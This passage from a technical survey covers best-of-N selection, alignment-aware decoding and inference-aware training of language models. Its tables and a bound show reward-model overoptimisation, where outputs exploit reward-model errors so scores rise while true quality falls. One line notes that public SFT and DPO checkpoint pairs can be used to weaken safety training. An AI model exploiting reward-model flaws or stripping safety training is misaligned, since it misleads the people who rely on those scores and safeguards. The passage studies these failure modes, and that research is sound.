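| 4 | 4% | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 15% | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| 64 | 47% | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.9 | 1.6 |

At N = 64, the average score has risen by four points, but quality is already lower than without selection. This is overoptimisation, the same pattern that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found during DPO training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved answers less and overoptimised less, but the relationship between the reward model's score and the true reward was similar for both.

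Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured the effect on questions with known answers, where accuracy is the true reward. They generated 20,000 answers per question and drew smaller samples from these to simulate different values of N. On GSM8K, with OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The table gives the change in accuracy for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, at N = 8,192.

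| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM, the largest | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The same search made Phi-3-Mini worse at school mathematics with one reward model and much better with another. The largest reward model wasn't always the best choice, so a user needs to test reward models on the task in question. (The MMLU figures are uncertain by about six points either way, so the drop with OASST there could be chance.)

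### How many samples are too many?

Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of a better target policy. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, then up to a constant factor

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the baseline's own answers. The coverage coefficient C measures how rare the target policy's answers are under the baseline. If the target policy always gives one answer and the baseline gives it with probability 0.01, C is 100.

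As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, while the second grows because there are more chances for a serious reward-model error. If we ignore constants and the logarithm and set R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms add up to 0.20 at N = 100, 0.33 at N = 1,000 and 1.00 at N = 10,000.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall increases with √N, so the growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. They point out that users may be unable to tell where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

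The best N depends on the accuracy of the reward model, which depends on how many preference pairs it learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies the equivalent question for a policy with a limit on its KL divergence, namely how that limit should change with the number of comparisons. For best-of-N, the bound above gives a rough estimate that the best N grows in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3), again ignoring the logarithm. If ε falls with the square root of the number of pairs, as sampling error often does, eight times as many pairs would only double the best N.

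### A more cautious way to select

Best-of-N takes the highest score no matter how narrow its lead. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, inference-time pessimism, which samples answers from

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\kappa}\right),$$

where π_ref is the baseline and r̂ the reward model's score. The user chooses κ, and the cut-off λ then takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm estimates λ from N samples, then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance.

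In the example with three kinds of answer, κ = 0.45 gives a cut-off of λ = 5, so ordinary answers get no weight. Good answers are 4 points above the cut-off and flawed ones 5 points above it. Their probabilities become 0.89 and 0.11, and the average true quality is 8.1, higher than best-of-N reached at any N in the table. Flawed answers remain uncommon because their slightly higher score gives them only a slightly larger weight. Drawing more samples doesn't change these probabilities, so quality no longer falls as N grows. But κ still needs tuning, because at κ = 0.01 the cut-off rises to 9 and only flawed answers remain.

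On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, this method raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 0.9%, while best-of-N lowered it by 5.6%. With the two better reward models, the methods performed about equally well. The comparison also favours this method because the researchers used the best κ but fixed N at 8,192. A smaller N might have avoided most of the loss.

Token-level decoders can overoptimise too, as alignment-aware decoding (AAD) did on the Skywork dataset when Berdoz and colleagues added beam search.

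### Does the gain survive at equal compute?

Since best-of-N is simple and works with any reward model, a more complicated decoder should beat it on the same baseline with the same compute. AAD uses about as much compute as sampling two answers, which is why Berdoz and colleagues compared it with best-of-2.

The AAD experiments also included best-of-N with N up to 50, and in one version the same reward model selected and graded the answers. On Skywork, best-of-N matched AAD at N = 4, using about twice as much compute. On Nectar and a chat dataset from the company Argilla, it still scored below AAD at N = 50. AAD therefore passes this test on all three datasets. Transfer Q\* hasn't passed it, because its published win rates don't include best-of-N.

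Best-of-2 can be easy to beat, though, because it chooses between two random samples, and both may be worse than the greedy decoding answer. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on Skywork, greedy decoding from the DPO-tuned model got an average reward of −3.7, while best-of-2 got −5.2. A fair comparison should therefore include greedy decoding, as this one did.

### Does another judge agree?

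A method that raises one reward model's scores may be exploiting that model's mistakes. Berdoz and colleagues evaluated answers to AlpacaEval prompts with both a reward model and GPT-4. For the models they trained on Nectar, the two evaluations often differed. The table gives AAD's win rates.

| Model | Against greedy DPO, reward model | Against greedy DPO, GPT-4 | Against best-of-2, reward model | Against best-of-2, GPT-4 |
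|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 98% | 76% | 95% | 76% |
| Llama 8B | 99% | 76% | 93% | 72% |
| Qwen 0.6B | 84% | 44% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen 4B | 85% | 54% | 74% | 50% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, the Llama models still showed a gain, but a smaller one than with the reward model. The gain almost disappeared for the Qwen models, and greedy decoding beat AAD on the smaller Qwen model. The two judges' results were much closer for the models trained on Skywork, where AAD beat greedy DPO decoding in 66% to 78% of comparisons according to the reward model and 73% to 77% according to GPT-4. A confirmed gain on one dataset is therefore not enough to show that a method works on others.

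A second judge may also miss a real difference. When Chittepu and colleagues varied the weight on harmlessness in best-of-N, the scores from the safety scoring models changed a lot, but the ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which tended to rate helpful answers as harmless too, hardly changed. Safety also needs a separate check because people can use public pairs of SFT and DPO checkpoints to weaken a model's safety training.

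### Do the models share their preference data?

Even a separate reward model may not provide an independent evaluation. In the AAD experiments on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and two other datasets, the reward model that graded the outputs was trained on every preference pair used to train the DPO model, and the test prompts came from a held-out 10% of the same dataset.

With this design, a higher reward could reflect better answers or just more of the dataset's quirks. If its labellers tended to prefer bulleted lists, for example, both the DPO model and the grader could learn to favour them, and a decoder that amplified the DPO model's preferences would earn a higher reward by adding more lists. Testing on held-out prompts rules out memorised answers but doesn't remove a bias found throughout the labels.

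For Skywork and Nectar, the graders were trained on the same preference data as the DPO models, although other developers had trained them and the prompts came from AlpacaEval. This overlap may explain part of the gap between the judges on Nectar. GPT-4 isn't fully independent either when a baseline was trained on UltraFeedback, since GPT-4 scored the answers in that dataset.

AAD did better with the published OLMo 2 models. Its responses beat greedy decoding from the SFT model 98% of the time at both sizes when scored by OLMo 2's own reward model. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they won 92% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 94% for the 13-billion one. A cleaner design would take the baseline's training pairs, the grader's training pairs and the test prompts from three unrelated sources.

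### Does the gain carry over to better baselines?

Weaker models have more room to improve. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from optimisation against a reward model but overoptimised by about the same amount. A decoding gain on a small baseline may therefore shrink on a larger one without any reduction in the risk of overoptimisation.

AAD and weak-to-strong search helped larger models about as much as smaller ones, but the extra tree search in W2S-AlignTree gave no advantage on two of the strongest models.

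A bigger gap in the evidence is that the published DPO-tuned models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, while newer open models often go through much more reinforcement learning. AAD's results with PPO-trained models were uneven, so its gains may not carry over to them. The SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 would allow a more up-to-date test.

### Is a DPO-tuned model a better starting point than its SFT model?

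In the ideal case, DPO makes answers with higher rewards more likely relative to those with lower ones. So if best-of-N selects with the same reward r, its expected reward is at least as high from the DPO-tuned model as from the SFT model, for any N.

The advantage can reverse if the user selects for a different reward, or if DPO training departed from the ideal. Preference training usually raises the average answer but can also make the answers more alike, which leaves less to gain from selecting among them. Suppose scores on a new reward follow a bell curve for both models, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the SFT model, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6 for the DPO-tuned model.

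| N | Expected best score, SFT model | Expected best score, DPO-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.21 |

The DPO-tuned model is the better choice until N is close to 30. For most users, who can draw only a few samples per prompt, its higher average would matter more than the lost variety.

Coverage is another way to describe this trade-off. If the best answer under the new reward has a probability of 0.02 in the SFT model and 0.002 in the DPO-tuned one, finding it takes an average of 50 samples from the SFT model and 500 from the DPO-tuned one. Scoring more samples also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake.

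None of the decoding studies discussed here ran best-of-N from both checkpoints with the same reward model, so how often this reversal happens is unknown. The closest evidence is from the Transfer Q\* experiments, which ran the token-level decoder ARGS from both. In one setup, Transfer Q\*'s win-or-tie rate against ARGS was 19 points lower when ARGS used the DPO-tuned baseline instead of the SFT model, which suggests that the baseline helped ARGS considerably. In the other two setups, the difference was under two points. An SFT model can also be a good enough starting point. In tests by Chittepu and colleagues, best-of-N from an SFT model earned higher helpfulness scores than SafeDPO.

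Training with reinforcement learning can remove variety from a model's answers. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B Instruct with ordinary GRPO on the average of two rewards, one for answers with a length near 50 and one for a length near 150. The model wrote only medium-length answers, which left best-of-N little to choose from for either reward. The researchers picked these rewards to conflict and didn't test DPO, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety a typical DPO-tuned model loses.

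A user with both checkpoints can settle the question for a particular task by giving both the same prompts, sampling a few dozen answers from each, and scoring them all. The user can then estimate the result for every smaller N by repeatedly drawing groups of N from those answers, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Training a model for its decoder

Developers can also train a model for the decoding procedure it will be used with. In best-of-4, an answer that is better than half of the model's output beats the other three samples only 12.5% of the time, while one that is better than 90% of the output does so 73% of the time. Training for best-of-4 should therefore make excellent answers more frequent, even if some other answers get worse, because selection will discard those.

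Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, judge a model by its win rate against the reference model when both use the same decoding procedure. They prove that for any such procedure, ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning finds the best policy if the reward is transformed in the right way. Their practical method has three steps:

1. Replace each raw reward with the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that it beats.
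2. Transform this share to suit the decoding procedure.
3. Train with reinforcement learning on the result.

Without special decoding, the second step is unnecessary and the objective matches IPO's. For best-of-N, Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and Reddit summaries. They also trained for harmlessness against an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the worst answer. After decoding, win rates were 3–8% higher than with leading alternatives, according to a judge other than the training reward model.

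*InfAlign* handles one reward at a time. Takakura and colleagues extend it to several rewards, so that one model can serve users who select for different things. In their simplest example, an answer is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y² and the other's is 1 − (1 − y)², so the first user prefers 0 and the second prefers 1.

| Training objective | What the model writes | Average reward, one sample | Average reward, best-of-2 |
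|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two rewards | Always 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rewards after best-of-2 | Any number, equally often | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The second model is worse when a user takes a single sample but better when each user picks their preferred answer from two. To train real models this way, the researchers estimate how much the reward after decoding would change if the model generated each sampled answer more often. They then use that estimate in GRPO in place of the usual reward.

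They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. It achieved better combinations of the two than ordinary GRPO did, but only with best-of-4. Larger reward models scored the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the method's answers.

With these methods, developers lose much of the convenience of reusing a published baseline. They have to run reinforcement learning again and know roughly how the model will be used, since the best policy for best-of-2 differs from the best one for best-of-8. These methods make most sense for a company that both trains a model and controls how it generates answers. A downloaded DPO-tuned model has been trained for ordinary sampling.
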